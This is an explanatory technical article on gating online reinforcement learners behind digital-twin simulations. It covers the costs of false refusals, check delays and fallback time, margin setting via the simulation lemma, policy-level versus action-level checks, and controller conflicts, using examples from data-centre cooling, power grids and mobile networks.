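# Safe online learning behind a digital twin: the costs of acting only after a simulated check

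## How a learner works behind a simulated check

An online learner is a program that changes its behaviour based on the results of its own actions while the real system is running. Researchers have built such programs to cool data centres, divide processing power in mobile networks and choose retry rules for web services. The learner has to try different actions, and some of them may break the system. One safeguard is to run each proposed action in a digital twin, a simulator of the real system, and allow only actions with acceptable predicted results. However, this check can block safe actions or allow harmful ones, it takes time, and it limits what the learner can find out.

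### Learning on a running system

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle. At each decision time *t*, the program reads the state *S<sub>t</sub>*, a set of variables that describe the system at that moment. It picks an action *A<sub>t</sub>* and receives a reward *R<sub>t</sub>*, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The system then moves to a new state. A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. An online learner keeps revising π as new data come in.

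Exploration means trying an action to learn its effect, rather than because it looks best. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, and its makers froze the policy before the races. By contrast, when a health app explores to learn when to send a patient a prompt, a badly chosen trial can burden the patient or lead them to delete the app.

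Barot and Borkhatariya (2026), in *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, measured the harm on a small web service. Once a minute, their learner chose among 30 configurations for coping with a faulty component. Some included very strict circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a component after too many failures. Sixteen configurations let more than half of all requests fail in at least one fault scenario, and the learner kept returning to them as it explored. The learner scored worse on the reward it was optimising than the unchanged default did in three of the four scenarios where a choice better than the default existed.

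That verdict depends partly on the scoring. The original reward had no floor, so a single minute of near-total rejection scored about −20. With a floor of −2, the same learner scores slightly higher than the default in two of those three scenarios and much higher in the third. The counts of failed or very slow requests are stronger evidence. When delays came in spikes, 8.5% of user requests failed under the exploring learner and 0.0% under the default. Under a severe steady fault, the figures were 9.4% and 1.0%. The experiments all ran on one laptop with artificial faults, and the default ran only once per scenario, so the sizes of these differences are rough.

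To reduce failures, Barot and Borkhatariya removed the strictest circuit breakers from the learner's options before any trial, set a minimum reward, and temporarily stopped using any configuration that had recently done badly. Failures fell to 2.3% with the delay spikes and 5.8% under the severe fault. A simpler learner with the same reduced set of options did about as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from ruling out bad actions in advance. A rule about settings was enough in their case, but a simulated check is meant for systems where nobody can tell from the settings alone which actions are dangerous.

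*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) counts the unsafe trials that different learning methods made on simulated servers that had to answer requests within 50 milliseconds. Two standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning each made more than 60,000 before they settled, which is more than any operator would accept on a live network. The paper's method, which starts from known causes and effects and expands cautiously from settings that look safe, made about six. The comparison is not quite even, because the standard algorithms were searching for the best policy while the new method was only mapping which settings are safe.

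### What counts as a digital twin

Digital twins are usually defined by the direction in which data flows between a real object and its digital counterpart. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a car to illustrate the two simpler cases. A digital model, such as a design drawing of the car, has no automatic link to the real object. A digital shadow receives data from the real object automatically, as a dashboard display receives mileage and speed. A digital twin also sends data back automatically, so a change on the digital side changes the real system. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) credits this typology to Kritzinger and colleagues. It also describes human-supervised twins, which are technically able to control the system but not permitted to.

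The word "twin" is often used more loosely. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses it for something that is a shadow under the paper's own definitions, on the grounds that security concerns make direct control very unlikely.

Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, surveyed 22 studies in which a twin supplied simulated experience or data to an AI system, and checked how many met the strict definition. Nineteen used a genuine twin, with data flowing in and control flowing out. Of these, 16 ran autonomously, two ran under human supervision, and one left the physical action to a person. Of the other three studies, two used digital shadows and one used a digital model.

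Nearly all the studies used the twin to train a program or generate data. Only one placed it between the learner and the real system, a role Liu and David call a "policy enforcer". Nine of the 22 had no procedure for updating the simulator. Seven of those nine, including the policy enforcer, still count as genuine twins, so a system can meet the data-flow definition while its simulator slowly goes out of date.

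For a simulated check, then, the useful definition puts the weight on the incoming data: a digital twin is a simulator of one particular real system that data from that system keeps up to date. The flow back can be as narrow as a verdict that releases an action or holds it. (A rough simulator that serves only to debug a learning pipeline, which the 2025 essay *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* calls a "vibe simulator", is a different tool.)

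### A machine hall with a temperature limit

Suppose a controller sets the fans of a machine hall, and the air reaching the machines must not exceed 27 °C. The state consists of the air temperature, the load on the machines and the weather outside. The action is a fan speed for the next hour. The incumbent policy, which is now running and believed safe, is an old fixed setting that uses 10 kWh an hour. A good learned setting would keep the air within the same limit using 7 kWh an hour. A candidate policy is any new policy the learner proposes to replace the incumbent.

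The problem in the invented hall also arises in real data centres. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a twin of a data centre's cooling system, where service agreements required air between 18 and 27 °C at the machines. Their learned policies saved energy in the twin largely by running the fans more slowly. The predicted saving was 3.08% when the learner controlled only the air handlers and 4.09% when it also set the temperature of the chilled water, far below the 30% in the invented hall. Zhang and colleagues did not measure either saving in the data centre itself.

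In the hall the reward is simply energy use with a minus sign, −7 or −10 for each hour. Heat needs its own number. A safety cost measures harm or rule-breaking over a run, here the minutes spent above 27 °C, and the cost limit is the most of it that the operator allows. If *J<sub>R</sub>*(π) is the expected total reward of a policy, *J<sub>C</sub>*(π) its expected total safety cost and *d* the cost limit, the task is to

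maximise *J<sub>R</sub>*(π) subject to *J<sub>C</sub>*(π) ≤ *d*.

Subtracting a penalty for overheating from the reward does not rule overheating out. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a collision with a penalty of −100, which a learner may still choose if it expects enough reward elsewhere. The same would happen in the hall. At 3 kWh saved per hour, 34 hours of savings outweigh a penalty of 100 for one overheating.

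*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a separate limit on expected cost does not forbid individual violations. If the hall may exceed 27 °C for one minute a day on average, then 99 days without overheating and one day with 100 minutes of it stay within the limit. An operator who wants the hall never to exceed 27 °C needs a different rule.

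### The loop, step by step

One pass through the loop in the machine hall goes as follows.

1. Sensors report the state of the hall. The twin takes in the same readings, so that the simulation starts from present conditions.
2. The learner proposes an action, say a fan speed that uses 7 kWh an hour.
3. The twin simulates the next hour at that speed and predicts a peak of 26 °C.
4. The checking program applies the pass mark, the rule that turns a prediction into acceptance or refusal. If the rule is "predicted peak no higher than 26.5 °C", the proposal passes.
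5. The controller runs the accepted speed. Had the prediction been 28 °C, or had the simulation failed to finish in time, the controller would have used the fallback, which here is the old setting at 10 kWh.
6. A log stores the state, the proposal, the prediction, the action that actually ran and the temperature that followed.
7. The learner revises its policy from the log. An engineer or an automatic routine corrects the twin where its prediction differed from the measurement. That difference is the fidelity gap.

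Published designs vary mainly in the middle of the loop. The DCVerse procedure of Zhang and colleagues draws several candidate actions from a store of trained policies and simulates each one. It replaces any unsafe candidate with the nearest action in the safe range, then picks the best of the results. A human expert may approve that choice, change it or fall back on a conservative policy. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) instead sends a refused plan back to the optimiser with a new constraint that rules it out, and the optimiser tries again. *TwinLoop* (2026) uses the twin for rehearsal. After conditions change, learners adapt their policies in the twin and then carry them over to the real system. Rehearsal can shorten trial and error, but it is not by itself a check, because the policies don't have to pass a test before they are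 carried over.

The log in step 6 has to record the proposed action separately from the one that ran. Bista notes that with any safety filter that alters actions, the learner must attach the outcome to the executed action. Suppose the check refuses the 7 kWh speed, the fans run at the old setting, and the hall stays at 23 °C. A learner that credits the 23 °C to the refused speed will wrongly conclude that low fan speeds keep the hall cool, and will propose them more often and on hotter days.

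### What the operator gains and loses

Most dangerous trials happen only in the twin. If the learner proposes a fan speed that would take the hall to 31 °C, only the simulated hall overheats. The learner can make that mistake a thousand times, using only computing time. However, the protection depends on how accurate the twin's predictions are. A false acceptance occurs when the check accepts an action that is unsafe on the real system, and the machines then overheat as they would have without a check. Engineers can look for such errors beforehand by trying to prove the twin wrong, which is called falsification.

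There are four losses to weigh against this. The machine hall uses 168 kWh in a full day on the learned setting and 240 kWh on the old one, so the learned setting saves 72 kWh a day.

A false refusal occurs when the check blocks an action that would have been safe. If the twin predicts 28 °C for a speed at which the real hall would reach only 26 °C, the refusal wastes 3 kWh for every hour it remains in effect.

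Simulation delays each action. The plan-and-retry design in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* accepts an extra round trip in every control cycle in exchange for validation. If the hall's twin needs ten minutes at the start of each hour and the old setting runs meanwhile, the operator loses half a kWh an hour, or 12 kWh a day. Ten minutes would be far too long for the faster controllers in the mobile network that Hammar and colleagues studied, which work on scales of 10 milliseconds to one second. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance when the load jumps and the hall needs more air at once.

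*Time spent on the fallback.* The old setting runs after both false and correct refusals, and whenever the twin is offline or a simulation does not finish. Six such hours in a day raise consumption from 168 to 186 kWh, which removes a quarter of the possible saving. Some of those hours also appear under blocked actions or delay, so an operator who adds up the losses should record a cause for each hour to avoid counting the same 3 kWh twice.

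When the check rejects an action, the learner gets no measurement of its effect. The log then contains only on-policy data, which are results for the actions the current policy takes, and these reveal little about other actions. Hammar and colleagues monitored a test network for 168 hours while processor allocations varied between 0.6 and 1.0 cores. Their estimates had little uncertainty inside that range and a lot outside it, until they deliberately set new values. In the machine hall, a twin that predicts temperatures 2 °C too high at low fan speeds will keep rejecting those speeds, so the learner never gets the readings that could correct the twin.

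The real hall may also change in ways the readings don't show. Suppose new motor software makes the fans much more efficient at low speed but no different at high speed, where the current policy runs them. The readings and the electricity bill stay the same, even though a lower speed would now be cheaper. This is hidden drift, a change that makes an action the best one in a situation where the current policy does not take it.

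## Choosing what to check and how long the check may take

A simulated check can apply to a single action, a whole system configuration, or a policy that will choose many actions. In the machine hall, the operator could test the fan speed for the next hour, a joint plan for fans, chilled water and computing jobs, or the learner's complete rule for setting fan speeds. This choice determines how often the twin must run and how quickly the learner can change its behaviour. Three designs from 2026 illustrate the options. Two use programs that finished training before the tests and the third uses an ordinary optimiser, so the results show how a check handles proposals but not how it affects learning.

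### Single actions: a power-grid controller

A power grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. When the two differ, its frequency drifts from the standard 60 Hz used in North America. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the output of 48 generators ten times a second. A neural network, trained on 12 hours of simulated operation under conventional control, proposes each adjustment. The proposal must pass two tests before it takes effect.

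The first test concerns the power lines. Changing a generator's output changes the flow on the lines, and for modest changes the relation is nearly linear, so one multiplication is enough:

new flows ≈ measured flows + *K* × change in generation.

Each entry in the table *K* gives the change in flow on one line for each extra megawatt at one place in the grid. The program rejects the proposal if any line would exceed its emergency rating. The check takes about 2 milliseconds.

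The twin then simulates the frequency over the next second. Simulating all 48 generators separately would take too long, so the twin combines them into one rotating machine:

(2*H*/ω<sub>0</sub>) · dΔ*f*/d*t* = Δ*P<sub>m</sub>* − Δ*P<sub>e</sub>* − *D*Δ*f*.

Here Δ*f* is the deviation from the standard frequency, which corresponds to ω<sub>0</sub>. Δ*P<sub>m</sub>* is the change in mechanical power driving the generators, Δ*P<sub>e</sub>* is the change in electrical power drawn from them, and *D* is the damping. The inertia *H*, in seconds, measures how strongly the spinning machines resist a change in speed. The calculation takes less than a millisecond. The twin rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz, where automatic systems start disconnecting customers, or would change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If either test rejects the proposal, the conventional controller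 sets the generators for that step.

Shamseldein tried the design on a simulated grid with 140 nodes, modelled on north-eastern North America. Wind turbines replaced the 14 largest generators, which reduced inertia from about 5.2 to 3.1 seconds. In 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the tests rejected 0.78% of proposals. An early version of the network had produced jumps of gigawatts, and the line test rejected all of its proposals. The rate fell after Shamseldein retrained the network to propose small changes instead of absolute output levels. A low rejection rate can therefore be due to better proposals as much as to the design of the check.

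The rate also varied enormously with the grid's inertia:

| System inertia | Proposals refused |
|---|---|
| 5.2 s (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 3.1 s (main setting) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 s | 11.5% |

Shamseldein attributes the high refusal rates to a network trained for the 3.1-second grid, but this cannot fully explain them. The training data covered inertias from 3 to 8 seconds. The original grid was inside that range and had nearly all its proposals refused, while the 2.1-second grid was outside it and had few refused. Chance in training also seems to matter, since a separately retrained version of the network had 95–100% of its proposals refused at every control interval tested.

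At such rates, the conventional controller is effectively running the grid. Relying on it sacrificed little performance here because it was already almost perfect on the paper's main measure, but in the machine hall every hour on the old setting wastes 3 kWh. The tests also provide little evidence about whether the check prevents accidents, because the simulation forced generation and demand to balance at each step, which kept the frequency close to 60 Hz under any controller.

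An action-level check evaluates only the proposed action, so the learner can revise its policy after every step. But every action has to wait for the twin and may be replaced. The twin must also be fast, which usually means simple. Shamseldein's twin merges all the generators into one, so it cannot show generators in one region swinging against those in another. It also simulates only one second ahead, so it would miss any harm that takes a minute to develop.

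### Whole configurations: a workload orchestrator

Some dangers come from combinations of choices. Three computing jobs may each be acceptable at a data centre but together exceed its cooling capacity. Checking each job while the other two are still elsewhere would miss this.

In *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, the digital twin checks complete plans. Every 5 to 15 minutes, an optimiser assigns jobs to data centres and routes their traffic to reduce carbon emissions and water use, using a simplified model of power, water and network limits. The twin then tests the plan for problems that this model leaves out or represents only roughly: insufficient cooling, brief power fluctuations, congested links and breaches of rules about where data may go.

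If the plan fails, the optimiser adds a constraint and tries again. Suppose the twin finds that jobs A, B and C together would overheat site 3. Let *x*<sub>3A</sub> equal 1 if job A runs at site 3 and 0 if it does not, and likewise for B and C. The new constraint could be

*x*<sub>3A</sub> + *x*<sub>3B</sub> + *x*<sub>3C</sub> ≤ 2,

which removes every plan that puts all three jobs there. A constraint that excluded only the exact plan just refused would achieve much less. Twenty jobs and eight sites allow 8<sup>20</sup> assignments, about 10<sup>18</sup>, and the optimiser could come back with the same three jobs at site 3 and one unrelated job moved.

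However, a mistake by the twin does more harm under the broader constraint. If site 3 could have cooled the three jobs, a single false refusal blocks every plan that contains them. Such constraints should also expire, since jobs that overheat a site in August may be harmless there in January.

The retries stop when a plan passes or the cycle runs out of time. If time runs out, the system keeps the current placement, which is safe only if it still suits the conditions, and alerts an operator. In five trial problems with eight sites and 20 jobs, the optimiser's median solution time was 0.12 seconds, but one problem took 60 seconds. Five solutions that slow would use up a five-minute cycle, leaving no time for the twin's simulations. The paper's scenarios are qualitative and include no refusal counts, so how many retries a real network would need is unknown.

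For a learner, the main drawback of this placement is sparse feedback. A five-minute cycle yields at most 288 results a day, while a controller that acts ten times a second gets 864,000. Each result also reflects the whole plan, so it is harder to tell which choice helped.

### Whole policies: DCVerse

DCVerse, the data-centre cooling system of Zhang and colleagues, uses two mechanisms. One is action projection, the step that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. For a proposed action *a* outside the safe set *A*<sub>safe</sub>, the result is

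*a*<sub>safe</sub> = arg min ‖*a*′ − *a*‖, over all *a*′ in *A*<sub>safe</sub>.

Here ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ measures how much the two actions' settings differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a mobile network, where a controller divides 100 blocks of radio capacity among three services. When the service that most needs fast responses has a delay of 7.8 milliseconds, above its limit of 6, the guard changes the division to 30, 60 and 10 blocks.

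Projection avoids a complete fallback, but the nearest safe action is not always the best one. Suppose either of two corrections would make a proposal safe in the machine hall. Raising the fan speed by a tenth of its range would use an extra 1 kWh an hour, and cooling the water by a fifth of its range would use an extra 0.4 kWh. Projection picks the fan correction because it changes the settings less, and wastes 0.6 kWh an hour.

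Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that projection can reduce the reward, so they recommend evaluating policies in the twin before using them. From a set Π of candidate policies, with any projection already built in, the twin selects

π* = arg max E[*R*(τ)], over all π in Π,

where τ is a simulated run that starts from the current state, *R*(τ) is its total reward and E denotes the average over possible runs. Because projection is part of each candidate, the comparison counts the energy that its corrections waste.

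For their case study, Zhang and colleagues trained many policies in the twin and discarded those that had trained poorly, used too much energy or broken the operating limits. Two of the remaining policies had the predicted savings of 3.08% and 4.09% reported earlier, and both kept temperature and humidity within the limits throughout the simulated evaluation.

The twin predicted six measured quantities with average errors between 0.50% and 2.89%. Its error for the power use of the whole cooling plant was 1.86%, which is large compared with a saving of 3.08%. Some of that error should cancel when the twin compares two policies.

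Once a policy has passed, it can respond to each new state without waiting for a simulation. It can also explore if it assigns probabilities to several actions. But the approval covers only the version that the twin evaluated and the conditions that the evaluation included. Each revision by an online learner must be evaluated separately. If the hall's learner revises its policy every hour and an evaluation takes a day, the running policy is always at least a day behind the learner's latest version.

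An operator can combine the two levels by evaluating policies slowly in a detailed twin and checking individual actions with a fast, simple one. The DCVerse procedure includes both, although the case study tested only policy evaluation.

### How much time the control loop leaves

A check has to share the available time with everything else the controller does. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, write the condition as

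*T*<sub>decision</sub> + *T*<sub>assurance</sub> + *T*<sub>enforcement</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>control</sub>.

*T*<sub>assurance</sub> is the time for the check. If a controller must act within 100 milliseconds and needs 30 to choose an action and 20 to apply it, the check can take at most 50 milliseconds.

The time available for a check can vary widely within one mobile network. The fast radio controllers mentioned earlier have between 10 milliseconds and one second, but Hammar and colleagues also describe slower ones that work over seconds to minutes. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenTwin* that one run of a network simulator takes minutes. A two-minute run would last 120 times as long as a one-second control loop and 12,000 times as long as a 10-millisecond one. Only the slowest controllers have time to simulate each decision in this way.

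The usual approach is to separate the fast work from the slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends placing simple safety guards close to the fast loop and leaving detailed evaluation in the twin to slower layers. OpenTwin follows this pattern. Its full simulator runs in the slower layer, where the system keeps it matched to the live network. A much faster model checks each proposed action in microseconds by predicting its effect.

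In tests, an energy-saving program subject to this check achieved about 40% of the saving that perfect foresight would have allowed. Speed accounts for only part of the shortfall, because the check also adds a safety margin based on the twin's recent errors.

The ten-minute check in the machine hall, repeated every hour, keeps the controller on the fallback for a sixth of the time and so cuts the average saving from 3 to 2.5 kWh an hour. More generally, suppose that every change in conditions requires a new check. If the saving on the learned setting is *s*, the check takes *c* minutes and conditions change every *T* minutes, then

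average saving = *s* × (1 − *c*/*T*), as long as *c* is less than *T*.

If conditions change every 20 minutes, the average saving is only 1.5 kWh an hour. If they change every 10 minutes, the saving is zero, because each approval arrives as the next change makes it obsolete. A simpler twin that needs one minute would raise the saving to 2.85 kWh an hour in the 20-minute case, provided its predictions were accurate enough to trust.

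The operator can also start the twin's check 10 minutes before each hour, using forecasts of the load and the weather, so that the approval is ready when conditions change. Suppose the forecast is close enough in eight hours out of ten, and the other two need a fresh check. The average saving is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.9 kWh an hour.

### Approvals that expire

A simulation starts from the state of the system at one moment, but the action runs later, when that state may have changed. Belter and Głąbowski illustrate this problem with a program that saves energy by switching off a carrier, a band of radio capacity, when traffic is low. At time *t*<sub>0</sub> the check approves the action. Before it runs, another program predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. At time *t*<sub>1</sub> the approved action is dangerous, although both programs worked correctly.

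They propose storing the conditions for an approval along with the action. A decision becomes *d* = (*a*, α, δ), where *a* is the action, α the assumptions behind it and δ the resources and other controllers it depends on. Just before execution, the system compares α and δ with current conditions. In the machine hall, an approval for the 7 kWh fan speed might require that the load stay below 65% and that nobody change the chilled water. If the load has reached 80% when the fans are due to slow down, the controller discards the approval. Comparing a few readings with stored limits takes far less time than running another simulation.

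If the conditions no longer hold, the system can modify, delay or reject the action. In the carrier example, it reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off. If the action has already run, the system can try to reverse it, but it needs a record of the previous state and a way to restore it. A carrier is easy to switch on again, but moving a running service back to its old site may be slow and disruptive. Belter and Głąbowski present an architecture but no experiments, so how long these extra steps would take on a live network is still unknown.

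The information may be old before the simulation begins. In the workload orchestrator, power meters may update every 30 seconds, carbon data every five minutes and water readings every hour. When a reading is too old, the system substitutes a forecast for slowly changing quantities and a cautious estimate for available power. It stops planning if no safe substitute exists, for example when it cannot determine whether a network link has failed.

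Execution can also be slow. Moving a job with 500 gigabytes of data over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 8 × 500 / 10 = 400 seconds, which is longer than a five-minute planning cycle. The orchestrator therefore tests its limits against both current conditions and those forecast for the time of execution.

### Several controllers at once

Actions that pass their checks separately can still cause an accident together. Suppose the machine hall is at 23 °C. One controller proposes slower fans, which would add 3 °C, and another proposes warmer cooling water, which would add 2 °C. The twin checks each proposal as if nothing else will change, so it predicts 26 °C for the fans and 25 °C for the water. Both proposals pass because the limit is 27 °C. If both are carried out and their effects add up, the hall reaches 28 °C.

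*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) calls this an indirect conflict because different settings affect the same result. In a direct conflict, two controllers request different values for the same setting. Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect, since the system only has to check for two commands for one setting. An implicit conflict arises from a less obvious connection that may show up only during operation.

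Almohammedi and colleagues studied a direct conflict between two programs that control a radio transmitter's power, one lowering it to save energy and the other raising it to improve coverage. The twin predicts the results of different compromises, and the system normally applies the one with the best predicted result. If recent predictions have been too inaccurate, the system instead uses the best setting it has already observed on the live network. In simulations with a badly inaccurate twin, this reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best choice, from 11.19 to 0.55. The method assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same over time. If it changes, the best setting on record may also be out of date.

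Checking proposals jointly becomes harder as the number of controllers grows. With *N* controllers there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 45 pairs for 10 controllers and 1,225 for 50. Belter and Głąbowski suggest comparing only those that share a resource or otherwise depend on each other. This reduces the work but requires a correct list of dependencies, and such a list is likely to miss implicit conflicts.

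A joint check also requires knowing which earlier commands took effect. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues found that the software on their test network could report a control request as successful even though the base station had never applied the change. A twin should therefore take its starting state from measurements, since relying on such reports would make it test the next action on a network state that differs from the real one.

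## Setting the pass mark and counting the good actions it blocks

In the machine hall, the limit is 27 °C and the pass mark has so far been a predicted peak of 26.5 °C. A lower mark would prevent more overheating but also block more safe fan speeds.

### From a prediction to a verdict

If the twin were never wrong, the pass mark could equal the limit. Because it is sometimes wrong, the operator subtracts a safety margin *m* from the cost limit *d*:

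accept if predicted cost ≤ *d* − *m*.

The twin's past errors are one guide to how large *m* should be. Suppose its errors in the hall follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A fan speed with a predicted peak of 26.5 °C then has a 16% chance of taking the hall above 27 °C. If the pass mark is lowered to 26.0 °C, a speed that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. But the lower mark also blocks a speed with a predicted peak of 26.2 °C, which would have stayed within the limit about 95% of the time.

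Results also vary with the load and the weather, so the operator may set a required probability, for example that at least 95% of simulated runs stay within the limit. If none of 200 runs overheats, the operator can be 95% confident that the overheating rate in the twin is below 1.5%. Further runs would narrow that figure without revealing anything about the twin's own errors, which are the same in every run. (Requiring a pass in several different simulators helps only where their errors differ.)

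### How one-step errors grow over a run

The half-degree margin suits predictions one hour ahead. A candidate policy may run for days, and each simulated hour starts where the previous one ended, so errors can build up. The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), limits the total error. Tangri and Calliess prove a version for safety costs in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026).

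Let each step cost between 0 and *c*, and let a cost *t* steps ahead count *g<sup>t</sup>* times as much as one now, where the discount *g* is between 0 and 1. The largest possible total is then *c* + *gc* + *g*²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − *g*). The lemma assumes that the twin has the right cost for every state and action, and that only its predictions of the next state can be wrong. The one-step gap *e* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the twin and the real system give to any set of next states, averaged over the situations that the policy meets in the twin. The starting gap *e*<sub>0</sub> is the same difference for the first state.

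1. Let *V*<sub>real</sub>(*s*) and *V*<sub>twin</sub>(*s*) be the policy's expected total costs from state *s*. Each equals the present cost plus *g* times the expected total from the next state, *s*′.

2. Subtract one from the other. The present costs cancel, and the rest splits into two parts:

   *V*<sub>real</sub>(*s*) − *V*<sub>twin</sub>(*s*) = *g*·(E<sub>real</sub>[*V*<sub>real</sub>(*s*′)] − E<sub>twin</sub>[*V*<sub>real</sub>(*s*′)]) + *g*·E<sub>twin</sub>[*V*<sub>real</sub>(*s*′) − *V*<sub>twin</sub>(*s*′)].

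   The first part is the effect of one wrong step. The second is the original difference again, one step later.

3. Apply the same formula to the second part, and keep going. This leaves a sum of one-step errors along a run in the twin, with weights *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on, which add up to *g*/(1 − *g*).

4. Since *V*<sub>real</sub> lies between 0 and *c*/(1 − *g*), a gap of *e* changes its expected value by at most *e*·*c*/(1 − *g*). The whole sum is therefore at most *g*/(1 − *g*) times that amount.

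5. A wrong starting state adds at most *e*<sub>0</sub>·*c*/(1 − *g*). Together,

   |real cost − twin cost| ≤ *c*/(1 − *g*) · (*e*<sub>0</sub> + *g*·*e*/(1 − *g*)).

To rule out a false acceptance on this basis, the operator must use the right-hand side as the margin. With *c* = 1, *e*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and *e* = 0.01, values that describe a good twin by most standards, the margin is 0.9 out of a possible total of 10 at *g* = 0.9, and rises to 99 out of a possible 100 at *g* = 0.99.

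In the hall, *c* = 1 could stand for an hour above 27 °C. A discount of *g* = 0.9 gives most weight to roughly the next ten hours, and 0.99 to the next hundred. If the cost limit is 2, a candidate passes at *g* = 0.9 when the twin predicts a cost of at most 1.1. At *g* = 0.99 the pass mark would be −97, so the check would block even a policy that never overheats the hall in the twin. Reducing the margin from 99 to 1 would take a one-step gap of about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the current gap.

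The margin grows so fast because 1 − *g* appears twice. A horizon ten times as long contains ten times as many steps that can go wrong, and each wrong step can affect ten times as many later steps. The lemma covers the case where every error puts the system in a bad state and it stays there, whereas a real hall usually cools down again.

A more careful calculation still leaves too large a margin for long runs. If the gap is at most 0.01 in every state, a simulated run and a real one can follow the same path with a probability of at least 0.99 per step. Counting the full cost *c* only after they separate gives a margin of 0.83 at *g* = 0.9 and about 50 at *g* = 0.99. The second margin is half of the largest possible cost, which makes it useless. Worst-case margins can work for checks that look a few steps ahead, but long runs need other evidence.

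### Using recorded costs as evidence

Tangri and Calliess propose a method, Dejavu, that uses the simulator only to train candidates. The decision to accept one depends on costs that the real system recorded under the incumbent policy. The program gives each recorded cost a weight, which is the product, over the actions so far, of

candidate's probability of the action / incumbent's probability of the action.

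Suppose the incumbent chooses a low fan speed 20% of the time and the candidate would choose it 40% of the time. A cost after one such choice counts double, and a cost after two in a row counts four times. The weighted average estimates what the candidate would cost before it has ever run. From this the program calculates an upper bound *U*, with a small fixed probability that the true cost is higher. It accepts the candidate if

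*U* + the largest possible cost after the recorded runs end ≤ *d*.

The bound stays valid no matter how often the program recalculates it, so the candidate can start as soon as there is enough data. The method also divides its allowance for error among all future candidates. In the experiments, the probability of ever running an unsafe policy was at most 10%, of which 2.5% was for the initial policy.

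An inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it can increase the amount of data required. That amount depends on the slack, the distance between the candidate's real cost and the limit. When costs vary a lot between runs, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Tangri and Calliess point out that many of the candidates that exhaust their data budget are safe but have too little slack. A margin in the simulator can reduce these false refusals by steering the learner away from candidates close to the limit.

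Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three simulated control tasks used to test it, and it earned more reward than the other safe methods. The tests used deliberately optimistic simulators and repeated each task 20 times. One of those other methods, an older test that also relies on recorded data, hardly ever changed its policy.

The machine hall could not use the method without changes. The hall currently runs at a fixed setting that never uses a low fan speed, so there are no recorded costs for low speeds to reweight. Dejavu also assumes separate runs under unchanging conditions, but the hall runs continuously as the seasons change.

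### Both errors in 1,000 proposals

Suppose a learner proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are unsafe. With one pass mark, the simulated check accepts 5% of the unsafe actions and refuses 10% of the safe ones. With a stricter mark, it accepts 1% and refuses 40%.

| | First mark | Stricter mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions accepted | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe actions refused | 95 | 380 |
| Share of refusals that are false | 67% | 88% |

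The stricter mark prevents two more accidents and blocks 285 more good actions. If each blocked good action wastes 3 kWh, that is an extra 855 kWh, or about 430 kWh per accident prevented. The stricter mark suits an operator willing to waste more than that to avoid one overheating.

As the learner improves and proposes fewer unsafe actions, good actions make up a larger share of those blocked. If only 5 of the next 1,000 proposals are unsafe, the first mark blocks 99.5 good actions and 4.75 bad ones, so 95% of its refusals are false. A mark that suited an inexperienced learner can therefore be too strict for a better one. The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay the same, but a learner that submits only the best-scoring of many candidates tends to select those that the twin overrates.

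### Good actions blocked by a perfect model

A shield blocks actions whose predicted risk is too high and substitutes others. Its permissiveness is the share of actions, or of safe policies, that it lets through unchanged. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield may have to block good actions even when its model of the system is perfect.

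Their proof also applies to the hall. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be hot or mild, and the operator accepts a 50% chance of overheating, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic easy. On either kind of day, the learner can choose a safe fan speed or one that is certain to overheat the hall. The learner meets the limit if it chooses the dangerous speed only on hot days or only on mild days, but if it does so on both, it is certain to overheat the hall.

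On the hot day, the shield receives a proposal for that day only. If it would allow the dangerous speed on both kinds of day, it lets the third learner through, but if it blocks that speed on either day, it interferes with one of the two safe learners. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Checking whole policies avoids the problem because the twin can simulate what a policy would do on both days.

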